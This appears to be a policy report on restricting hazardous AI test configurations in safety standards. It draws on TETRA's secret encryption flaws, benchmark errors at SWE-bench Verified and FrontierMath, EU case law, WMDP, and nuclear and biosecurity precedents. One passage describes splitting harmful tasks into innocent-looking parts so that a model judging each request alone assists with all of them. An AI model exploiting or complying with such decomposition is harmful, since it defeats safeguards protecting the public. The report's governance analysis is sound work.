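Exact detail doesn't always make a better test, either. A laboratory that follows a fixed configuration may miss what users can do with other software, much as ARC Prize's standard harness understated what GPT-6 Astra could do with OpenAI's usual settings. An assessor who relied on one exact configuration could be very confident in a score that was much too low.

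The best public clause for a dangerous subject therefore combines the first two versions. It requires a result close to the maximum and treats the listed tools and budget as a minimum, so a laboratory must use better tools if they are available. The committee could also publish an exact configuration for a harmless task and require laboratories to reach a known score on it first. This would expose incompetent testers without giving anyone a method for causing harm, although skill on a harmless task doesn't guarantee skill on the hazardous one.

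### Harmless details that are dangerous together

Even a careful committee can misjudge what is safe to publish if it reviews capability details and harmful-use details separately. A capability detail explains how to make a model better at something, such as a scaffold that helps it use scientific software. A harmful-use detail explains where a better model would matter, such as which stage of an attack most people fail at. Someone with only the capability detail may not know which task to give the stronger model, while someone with only the harmful-use detail knows what help they need but may not be able to get it from the model.

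Each detail makes the other more useful because someone misusing a model needs both. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of identifying the right stage and, separately, a 2% chance of getting a model to complete it. The chance of doing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Suppose also that each detail, if published, would raise a different one of these chances to 20%. If the committee publishes one detail, the combined chance rises to one in 250. If it publishes both, the combined chance rises to one in 25.

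A reviewer who examined each detail alone would find that it added 0.36 percentage points, for a total of 0.72. Publishing both details actually adds 3.96 points, five and a half times as much. The numbers are again invented, but the combined increase is larger than the sum of the separate increases whenever success requires both kinds of knowledge and readers are short of both.

Song and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI models. Users can split some harmful tasks into parts that each look innocent, so a model that judges each request separately may help with all of them. Committees can make the same mistake when one working group writes about elicitation and another about misuse. Putting the two texts in separate standards offers little protection if each refers readers to the other.

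It is safer to describe the harmful use, the enhancement method, or both only in general terms. In biology, many people need to understand the threats, including laboratory managers and health officials, but only a few specialist testers need an exact configuration. The committee can therefore publish a fairly informative threat model and leave out the configuration. In computer security, public catalogues already describe methods of attack in detail, so the committee has to assess any new enhancement method on the assumption that every reader can combine it with those catalogues.

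## What is lost when part of a standard is withheld?

If a committee leaves its exact test configuration for hazardous biology out of the public text, most of the people who might have found a mistake in it can't see it. Companies may have to pass a test they can't read, and those who can read it gain an advantage. Committees have little experience with confidential annexes to AI standards, so the best evidence on these problems comes from radio encryption, AI benchmarks and European law.

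### Mistakes in secret text

TETRA is a European standard for two-way radio. Police forces, ambulance services, armies, railways and power companies use it in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995 and published most of the specification, but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Equipment makers could obtain the algorithms only if they signed a confidentiality agreement and protected their products against reverse engineering. TETRA was therefore structured much like an AI standard with a restricted annex.

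The algorithms stayed secret for more than two decades, until three researchers at a Dutch security firm extracted several of them from an ordinary Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reported five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One was in TEA1, the algorithm that most operators of critical infrastructure use. Buyers believed it had an 80-bit key, which would leave an eavesdropper about 1.2 × 10²⁴ keys to try. But a step in the algorithm cut the key to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute on a standard laptop.

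The weakness was deliberate. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, chair of ETSI's TETRA committee, said export rules would not have allowed a stronger key. A separate group of cryptographers, some of them government employees, had designed the algorithm, and the committee learned about the shorter key only when it received the finished software. Manufacturers also knew the key length, but it was confidential, so their customers generally didn't.

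Meijer and colleagues argue that the restrictions hindered academics far more than spies or criminals, who could steal the specification or take a radio apart without worrying about the law. They think hostile states probably had the algorithms already. The researchers' firm, Midnight Blue, has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the flaws, but that isn't very reassuring because nobody could detect an attack on TEA1. A power company that had known about the 32-bit key could at least have added its own encryption.

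One of TETRA's most serious flaws didn't depend on the secret algorithms, and a researcher could have found it in the published part of the standard. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy discouraged people from studying TETRA. If they are right, a restricted annex could also reduce scrutiny of the public clauses around it.

ETSI met the researchers in January 2022 and released a revised standard that October. It also introduced three new algorithms and again kept them secret. Murgatroyd said that governments had strongly recommended secrecy, though he accepted that ETSI could have decided otherwise. When the findings became public in July 2023, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor", pointed out that the researchers had found no weaknesses in two of the other algorithms, and recommended end-to-end encryption for users of TEA1.

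Three months later, the committee agreed unanimously to publish all the algorithms, old and new, at a meeting that included operators, users, manufacturers and governments. In its announcement that November, ETSI (2023) said public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a technology is in wide use. It published the algorithms in 2024.

Independent experts soon found an odd design in TEA3, which emergency services outside Europe use, but no practical way to break it. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues report that one part of TEA3 repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps, although a register of that size could run for 2⁸⁰. They also worked out an attack that would recover about three quarters of possible keys, but it needs an input of at least 32 bits and TEA3's is 29 bits long. ETSI's written specification contained an obvious error,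 so they had to use the version that Midnight Blue had recovered from the radio.

Before publication, Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about another oddity in TEA3. They told him it wasn't a problem and gave no details. They may well have been right, but nobody who depended on TEA3 could check.

Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the same researchers had found flaws in the end-to-end encryption that ETSI had recommended. According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, the version they examined reduced its key to 56 bits, apparently for export reasons again, and customers had received no clear warning. The industry association that developed this encryption had joined ETSI in recommending end-to-end encryption in 2023. A 56-bit key is still about 17 million times harder to guess than a 32-bit one, so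 the advice was an improvement, but a customer who followed it could have replaced one undisclosed weakness with another.

A standards committee could fairly reply that encryption is a special case. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, which users can change whenever they like. A method for strengthening a model has no key. It may be harmful to publish because it works, and no amount of expert review would change that. A few testing laboratories may also be able to keep a secret longer than ETSI could, because ETSI's secret was inside millions of radios. TETRA therefore isn't a good argument for publishing a dangerous configuration.

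The TEA1 case supports publishing how well the secret part of a standard works. Customers needed to know that the key was only 32 bits long, not how the algorithm worked, and ETSI could have told them the key length without revealing anything else. An AI standard could similarly publish how often graders disagreed on a restricted test, which kinds of model the test suits, and when someone outside the working group last checked it, because none of this information would make a model stronger.

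### Errors in public and private tests

The benefit of secrecy is clearer for test questions, because a model that saw the answers during training can get a misleading score. Two well-known benchmarks that don't measure dangerous abilities, one public and one mostly private, show how tests can go wrong under each arrangement.

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the faulty ones. Three engineers reviewed each problem.

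OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

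The audit's 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. But it chose to audit problems that a model struggled with, so flaws are probably less common among the rest.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a feature from a later version of the software.

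Keeping SWE-bench Verified private would have only partly prevented this. The problems and their solutions came from public code that many developers train their models on, so a model could have learned the answers without seeing the benchmark.

Seeing the answers raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. For a safety standard, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose a standard requires extra protections at a score of 60%, and a model can solve 70% of the tasks. If a fifth of the tasks have wrong answer keys, spread evenly, the model will score 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and the standard will not require the protections. A score that is too high might delay a harmless product, which is expensive but easier to correct.

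FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had this kind of error even though only 12 of its problems are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". After the correction, every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed much the same. The old version was still roughly right for comparing two companies, but anyone who had used it to judge how close AI was to research-level mathematics would have underestimated every model. A safety threshold depends on this second kind of judgement.

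The two error rates are weak evidence about whether public or private tests are better, because OpenAI audited a hard subset while Epoch reviewed the full set, and errors in mathematics are different from errors in software tests. Publication also didn't lead to a quick correction, since SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

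The clearest difference is in who could check the tests. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, but other organisations could check its claims about the flaws. Epoch reviewed the problems itself, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Most people who relied on FrontierMath had to wait for its owner to look for mistakes. They first learned the scale of the errors in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. They still can't check most of the corrections.

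OpenAI concluded that the industry needs more tests written in private by experts. This is good advice for avoiding leaked answers, and a committee that already wants to keep hazardous questions secret has even more reason to follow it. But the committee should also have an outsider check some of the questions.

That check wouldn't have to cover every problem. If 42% of the problems in a set have errors, the chance that ten randomly chosen problems are all sound is about 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%. An outside mathematician who carefully checked ten FrontierMath problems would almost certainly have found at least one mistake, assuming the errors were recognisable. Checking ten problems of that difficulty might take weeks, but that is little work for a test on which other people base important decisions.

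### Rules that people can't read

Secrecy raises a different problem when a standard has legal force. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on testing products for nickel. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, the European standards body that had produced them. A lower court agreed with the Commission, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P).

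All four were harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to fill in the technical detail of an EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer can usually try to prove compliance another way, but this may be difficult and expensive. The court held that these legal effects make harmonised standards part of EU law. People need to know what the law requires to protect their rights and to check whether others are complying, and the court decided that this public interest outweighed CEN's commercial interests.

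The judgment concerned access to documents that the Commission held. It didn't abolish copyright in standards or require standards bodies to put all their work online for free, and it doesn't cover an ordinary ISO standard with no role in EU law. It will matter for the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act, because those are intended to become harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, which depend on sales of their standards, have since taken the Commission to court over the release of harmonised standards that include their text.

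A restricted annex on hazardous tests would raise a question of public security, which the toy case did not. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, the Commission has to weigh commercial interests against any public interest in disclosure. If disclosure would undermine public security, the Commission has to refuse without weighing the two. It could therefore probably withhold a dangerous configuration lawfully, but it would have to give reasons that a court could review and release any parts of the standard that the exception didn't cover.

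Even if an annex may be kept secret, people may not have to obey it. In the Heinrich case (C-345/06), an airport had stopped a passenger from boarding with tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of prohibited items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation on aviation security. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. An AI developer with its own copy of a confidential annex would be in a different position from the passenger, but the case still suggests that a binding duty should be in the public text and that an annex should contain only the means of checking it.

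If a standard published its thresholds and the general form of its tasks, and kept only the hazardous questions secret, most of the objection that people can't read the rules would no longer apply. Driving tests work in a similar way, since everyone can read the rules of the road but examiners may keep the route secret.

Withholding the tasks works less well when a developer's model gets a bad result. A learner who fails a driving test saw what happened and can ask what went wrong. But if an assessor says only that a model crossed a threshold on confidential tasks, the developer can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the answer key is wrong. The FrontierMath corrections show that a wrong answer key is a realistic possibility. Someone who doesn't work for the assessor needs to be able to see the tasks and settle the dispute.

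### Influence for insiders

Employees of large AI developers are likely to be among the few who see a restricted annex, because they have much of the relevant expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes standard-setting as generally led by industry and warns about industry capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The usual protection is to involve many other people, which is harder when part of the text is confidential.

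A company that helped to write a secret test would know what its next model would be tested on. It could propose its own agent software as the required configuration, so competitors would have to test their models with software designed for another company's model. It could also claim that an embarrassing result was too dangerous to publish. There is no documented case of a developer using a restricted AI standard in these ways, but outsiders would struggle to recognise one.

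FrontierMath is an example of privileged access to a private test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owns them and can see the questions and answers, except for a set that Epoch withholds. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell them about OpenAI's involvement.

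None of this shows that OpenAI trained its o3 model on the problems. The set Epoch kept back also offers some protection, because Epoch would have reason to be suspicious if a model did much better on the problems its developer could see than on the others. But people who read about o3's record score couldn't take OpenAI's access into account until they knew about it.

Companies also withhold much information that has little to do with safety. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The average fell partly because the index used new questions and included new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about their training data, the amount of compute they used and the effects of their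 models after release.

An attacker would gain little from knowing how much electricity a company used or how many people rely on its chatbot. Commercial interests and fear of lawsuits are more plausible explanations for most of this secrecy. IBM's score isn't a fair target for every developer, since a company with less capable models has fewer dangerous results to protect. But the index is a good reason to be sceptical when a developer gives safety as a general explanation for withholding information.

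Withholding part of a standard could put smaller firms at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended to exclude them. Companies needed a licence even to install, repair or destroy equipment containing TEA2, the algorithm for European emergency services. A small AI company might similarly need approved premises and staff before it could read a restricted test. If it couldn't afford them, it would have to pay an approved laboratory or rely on a larger competitor. Consumer groups and other campaigners would have to comment on a draft without seeing its most important part.

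Countries outside the group that writes a standard may have the most to lose when part of it is withheld. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groups for writing AI safety standards. The smallest consists of the ten countries and the EU that first signed the Seoul Declaration on AI, which are fairly close politically. The paper rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rates a group as broad as the present ISO/IEC committee, whose members include Brazil, Egypt and India, low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group that includes both the United States and China rates medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise.

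The paper suggests that the Seoul group set standards such as safety thresholds. Its governments are also the most likely to trust one another with hazardous details. The most sensitive rules could therefore come from the narrowest group, and other countries would have to accept test results without being able to examine the tests. They might reasonably doubt that a threshold chosen elsewhere suits them. For instance, a country with few public laboratories may be much less able to respond to an outbreak than the countries that decided how much risk was acceptable.

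Murgatroyd described cases in which export authorities refused to let western European companies sell TETRA's TEA3 algorithm abroad, so the companies supplied TEA1 instead. TEA1 was weaker, and the confidentiality rules prevented foreign buyers from learning how weak it was.

A standards body can restrict access and still admit independent reviewers, including people from smaller firms and excluded countries. Zero Day's interviewer suggested that ETSI could let outside researchers examine its secret algorithms and publish their findings once it had fixed the problems. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with this and said it would have been a great idea for the Midnight Blue research. This would keep dangerous details from most readers and still expose many of the mistakes.

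Midnight Blue's conduct suggests that independent reviewers can be careful. The researchers gave affected organisations more than a year and a half to respond before going public. They published the algorithms because they believed the secrecy was harmful, but they did not release code for carrying out the attacks.

ETSI neither chose nor paid the researchers. Their money came from the NLnet Foundation, a non-profit, through a fund that the European Commission supported. The project took more than two and a half years and needed people who could break into a protected radio chip. Without that grant, TEA1's users might still believe they have an 80-bit key.

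A standards body that wants this kind of review for a restricted annex therefore has to find money for it. Letting the largest developers pay and choose the reviewers would bring back much of the original problem. Government experts may not be independent enough either, as ETSI's reliance on British cryptographers illustrates, because a security agency can have its own reasons for tolerating a weakness. Before they begin, reviewers also need written permission to tell the public that they have found a serious error, even if they can't explain what it is.

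## How can a public standard keep some details restricted?

A standards body can keep dangerous details out of a standard in several ways, most of which don't involve a secret document. More secretive methods are harder to run and check, so the body should choose the least secretive one that protects the details and still lets somebody tell good testing from bad. It should decide whether it needs a secret annex before raising money to have one reviewed.

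### Options without a secret annex

Everyone reads the same outcome-based requirement in full, and an assessor judges the laboratory's records and reasons against it. If the assessor can't recognise a weak test, a trial run would help. A specialist could train a harmless model to hide its skill at transcribing old letters, and the assessor could see how much of that skill the laboratory recovers. A laboratory that recovers only a fifth of it shouldn't be testing anything dangerous. The trial is imperfect, because recovering a hidden skill isn't the same as building one with new tools.

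The committee can also name a harmless proxy for the dangerous task. An early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (later versions have 3,668) and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists started from threat models, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

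During screening, the team immediately removed any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export rules.

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test of the proxy. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers used further training to remove much of the models' hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the public questions measured the right kind of knowledge, although it comes from only two models. A committee could likewise publish a proxy and keep a small sensitive set private to check it against.

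Anyone can read the WMDP questions, so an assessor can repeat a laboratory's test exactly. But a proxy like this becomes less reliable over time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, describes the biology questions as "known to be gameable". When it left out every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, 868 of the 1,273 biology questions remained.

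Models have also become too good at WMDP. Li and colleagues took a low score as a sign that a model probably lacked dangerous knowledge, but they didn't treat a high score as proof of danger. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. If every capable model gets a high score, the test can no longer rule out dangerous knowledge in any of them. Developers still use WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on its chemistry questions, with the caveat that multiple-choice scores don't directly show how models differ in their practical ability to misuse chemistry.

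Another option is to publish results without the methods behind them, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did with its cyber evaluations in 2026. AISI published the success rates, the token budgets and the time an expert would need, but not enough detail for readers to rerun the simulated attacks, so they had to trust AISI or wait for another tester with its own tasks. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members were government institutes from nine countries and the European Commission, planned joint testing exercises. If two institutes test a model separately and get similar scores, the result is less likely to come from one institute's mistake, though both could have made the same mistake, such as giving the model too few tokens.

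A redacted report reveals more of the method, but at least one outsider should see what is missing. Under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, a developer loses no marks for omitting a sensitive detail if it confirms in the report that it shared it with an independent party, such as an AI safety institute. That party must also provide a statement about the detail.

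STREAM gives each criterion one point, half a point or no points. For elicitation, a developer earns half a point by listing how it prompted the model, how it generated answers, and which tools and scaffolding it used. A full point requires much more detail, including limits on time or tokens. An outside party can vouch for the testers' thoroughness if the details that would show it are too dangerous to publish.

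*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. No report fully described its elicitation, and none gave an example question. The researchers suspect that developers left out some details for fear of helping attackers or competitors. They recommend showing those details to a third party who can publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

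An outsider's statement also has limits. STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test. A developer could also choose an outsider who rarely objects.

The most restrictive option is an annex that only approved laboratories and assessors can read. The public standard states the requirement, and the annex gives the method for testing it. An assessor with access can repeat part of the test and compare the scores. An annex can fail if it leaks, or if it suffers from the hidden errors and insider influence that made TETRA's secret algorithms bad for its users.

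ISO and IEC drafting rules generally require any document that a standard depends on to be publicly available. An ISO committee would therefore probably have to put the whole requirement in the standard and leave the restricted method to a separate organisation. This would also keep every binding duty public.

### Lessons from nuclear security and biology

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long divided a threat model between public and restricted documents. Nuclear power plants must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a defined level of attack. The public regulation describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider, and it lists broad types of weapon and vehicle. The specifics, such as how many attackers to expect, are in guidance restricted to people who have passed a background check and need the information for their work.

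The NRC checks compliance by staging mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years, rather than relying on paperwork. The closest equivalent for AI would be for an assessor to run the restricted test on a model that a laboratory had already cleared.

Publishing the outline lets outsiders argue about it. The campaign group Public Citizen and others went to court because the regulation didn't require plants to defend against attacks from the air. They lost in 2009, but they could see what was missing. Outsiders had more trouble judging the restricted part. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected. The NRC said further analysis had led to the changes. The auditors didn't claim otherwise, but they warned that the process made it look as if the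 NRC had based the threat on what companies were willing to defend against.

An AI standards committee can copy the NRC's division of text into public and restricted parts more easily than it can copy the NRC's enforcement. The NRC licenses a few dozen sites in one country, and its confidentiality rules are legally enforceable. The committee has volunteers from 49 countries and no power to punish a leak.

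The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research shows the risk of withholding details before arranging access for people who need them. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider withholding those details if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

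Nobody found a way in time to share the full papers only with qualified scientists. It was unclear who would decide which scientists qualified, or how to keep a paper secret once hundreds of people had it. Export rules were another problem, because they usually exempt published research but may apply to a restricted version. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts, most of them from influenza research and public health, preferred full publication after a delay. The US board then reviewed revised manuscripts and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

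The board also became involved late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts. Committee drafts create the same problem, because people read the details before the standard is published.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) had its access arrangements ready when it was published. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that screening software often missed the new versions. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

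*Science* published the paper, but the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers have to say who they are and why they want the material, biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The plan also covers releasing material that is no longer dangerous and choosing a successor if IBBIS closes.

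The IBBIS scheme is the best available precedent for a restricted annex, though it is too new to have shown how well it protects restricted information or how fairly it treats applicants. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme. That is reasonable for storing one study's data, but a standards body would need more independent funding. Laboratories would also need quick decisions on access, because waiting months for an annex could delay a safety test until after a model's release.

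### What AI rules require when a developer withholds something

California and New York have laws on redactions by AI developers. These laws don't apply to standards bodies, but a committee can borrow from them. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

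A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Requiring developers to explain redactions makes it harder for them to rely on vague appeals to safety. Requiring them to keep the original text preserves the evidence if someone later questions a redaction. But the clause doesn't require developers to show the redacted passages to anyone, so a bad redaction could go unnoticed for five years, after which the developer may delete the original.

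The largest developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to it. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office does not receive the parts left out of a published report through either of these documents.

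New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the same grounds for redaction as California's law, along with duties to justify redactions and keep records. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules on reporting and publication. That office could decide what counts as an adequate justification for a redaction, which would be valuable because developers now have little guidance.

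The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and they give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials can therefore read the restricted details, but the public may see very little.

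A standards committee could combine these approaches. It could use California's wording, which would require it to explain every omission, and follow the EU's arrangement and STREAM in having someone outside the company or committee read the omitted material. The committee should also distinguish between safety and trade secrets, which California lists side by side, as reasons for withholding details. If it lets a company keep its agent software confidential for commercial reasons, it should give that reason and not describe the software as dangerous.

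### A procedure for the drafting committee

The committee needs to settle its procedure before anyone writes the clause about tools. Seven steps would cover most cases:

1. **Screen proposals before circulation.** At ISO, every participating member sees a proposal before a working group exists. Proposers should therefore describe the test in outline and send any exact configuration to a small screening panel. The panel should include a specialist in elicitation and a specialist in misuse. It also has to screen comments from national bodies, since a helpful expert might send in a better method than the one in the draft.
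2. **Sort the details.** The panel can use the five questions about severity, novelty, the hardest step, available fixes and reversibility. It should then read the capability details and the descriptions of harmful use together.
3. **Move sensitive details out.** The panel should first try to replace a dangerous detail with an outcome, a minimum budget or a proxy. Anything that testers still need goes into the annex, which should never be on the committee's shared platform.
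4. **State publicly what is missing and why.** The notice should appear in the first draft, so that comparing versions reveals nothing.
5. **Name a holder.** The holder has to agree in advance to store the annex, judge applications and pay for outside review. If nobody will, the committee should rewrite the requirement so that it doesn't need an annex.
6. **Allow appeals.** A laboratory may want to challenge a refusal of access, a developer may dispute a test result, and a member of the working group may think a detail is harmless. The people who decide an appeal must be able to read the annex and shouldn't work for the holder.
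7. **Set a review date.** A year is probably long enough. If the method has become common knowledge, the committee can publish it. If it no longer brings out the best in newer models, the committee should replace it.

Li and colleagues' rule that one objection is enough to remove a question is a sensible starting point for the screening panel, but it will also remove harmless details. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous detail 20% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5% of the time. If they err independently, all three will miss a dangerous detail in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases, but the panel will remove 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the harmless details. These rates are invented, and real reviewers with similar training would tend to miss the same things. Still, a cautious panel will withhold a good deal that it shouldn't, and appeals are the way to restore those details.

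A public notice for the clause about tools could be quite short. This one is invented:

> Annex C is restricted because its agent software, settings and prompts for one test of hazardous biology could help someone strengthen a model for a harmful purpose. The annex adds no requirements to this standard. Accredited laboratories may apply to the holder for access, and the holder will reply within 30 days. An independent panel hears appeals. Two outside reviewers checked the annex in March 2027 and found no serious errors. Graders agreed on 91% of answers. The committee will review the restriction by March 2028.

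Readers learn from the public notice how reliable the test is and whom to ask about it, but they get nothing they could use to strengthen a model. The notice leaves out the names of the specialist software and how much each tool improved the score. The committee should use the same notice format for every annex so that none stands out.

### Who should hold the annex?

The holder of the annex needs enough expertise to notice when it is wrong, enough independence to say so, and the ability to reach laboratories in different countries. None of the likely candidates is strong on all three.

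| Possible holder | Competence | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national AI safety institute | High in a few countries, sometimes with access to classified material | Separate from companies, but often needs their cooperation | Mainly one country |
| The international network of institutes | Varies widely between members | Members can check one another | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, without China |
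| Accredited auditors | Scarce for the most dangerous subjects | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Potentially worldwide |
| The Frontier Model Forum | High, because its members build the models | Low, because its members fund it | Its member companies |

A national AI safety institute is the best choice to hold restricted details about hazardous biology or cyberattacks. Adan, Guest and Araujo argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that these institutes are well placed to run tests that involve national security because they combine technical skill with government connections. The paper also mentions the criticism that institutes are too close to AI companies. An institute that depends on companies for early access to their models has a reason to avoid upsetting them, so someone else should hear appeals against its decisions.

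The network would reach further, but it can't easily hold restricted details. In 2024 Adan and colleagues described it as more a group of separate organisations than a single one, and suggested giving it a secretariat and tiers of membership. Full members would have access to all shared resources but would need strong cybersecurity. For tests related to national security, they thought it might be best to share methods only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

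That restriction would leave out many of the countries that most need reassurance, but each extra copy adds risk. If each institute with a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with two institutes and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, with ten. The 2% is a guess, and the risks may not be independent. But a committee that gives every member of the network a copy should assume that the annex will eventually become public. Thurnherr adds that if an institute shares confidential information too widely, companies may stop giving it information voluntarily.

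Accredited auditors are private firms or laboratories that a recognised body has checked for competence. They could work in many countries, but few are ready for this. According to a 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have delayed annual third-party audits until 2030 to give auditors time to build capacity. The enacted law does not require these audits. New York's legislators also dropped a third-party audit from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If either state makes audits mandatory later, many more people will need to read restricted tests, and the holder of those tests will have to train and approve these readers.

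Auditors are therefore better suited to using an annex than to holding it. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert workshop where participants suggested that institutes could coordinate third parties as well as test models. An institute could hold the annex, approve auditors to use it and recheck a sample of their results. The same arrangement would suit evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. They would know the company's models and records well, but they would work beside people who would benefit from seeing the test, so the annex should stay on the institute's own equipment.

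The Frontier Model Forum has the expertise to find technical mistakes and could comment on a draft annex through a few named specialists. It shouldn't hold the final version, because its members would then keep the test that decides whether their own models need extra protection, and competitors outside the Forum would have to ask them for access.

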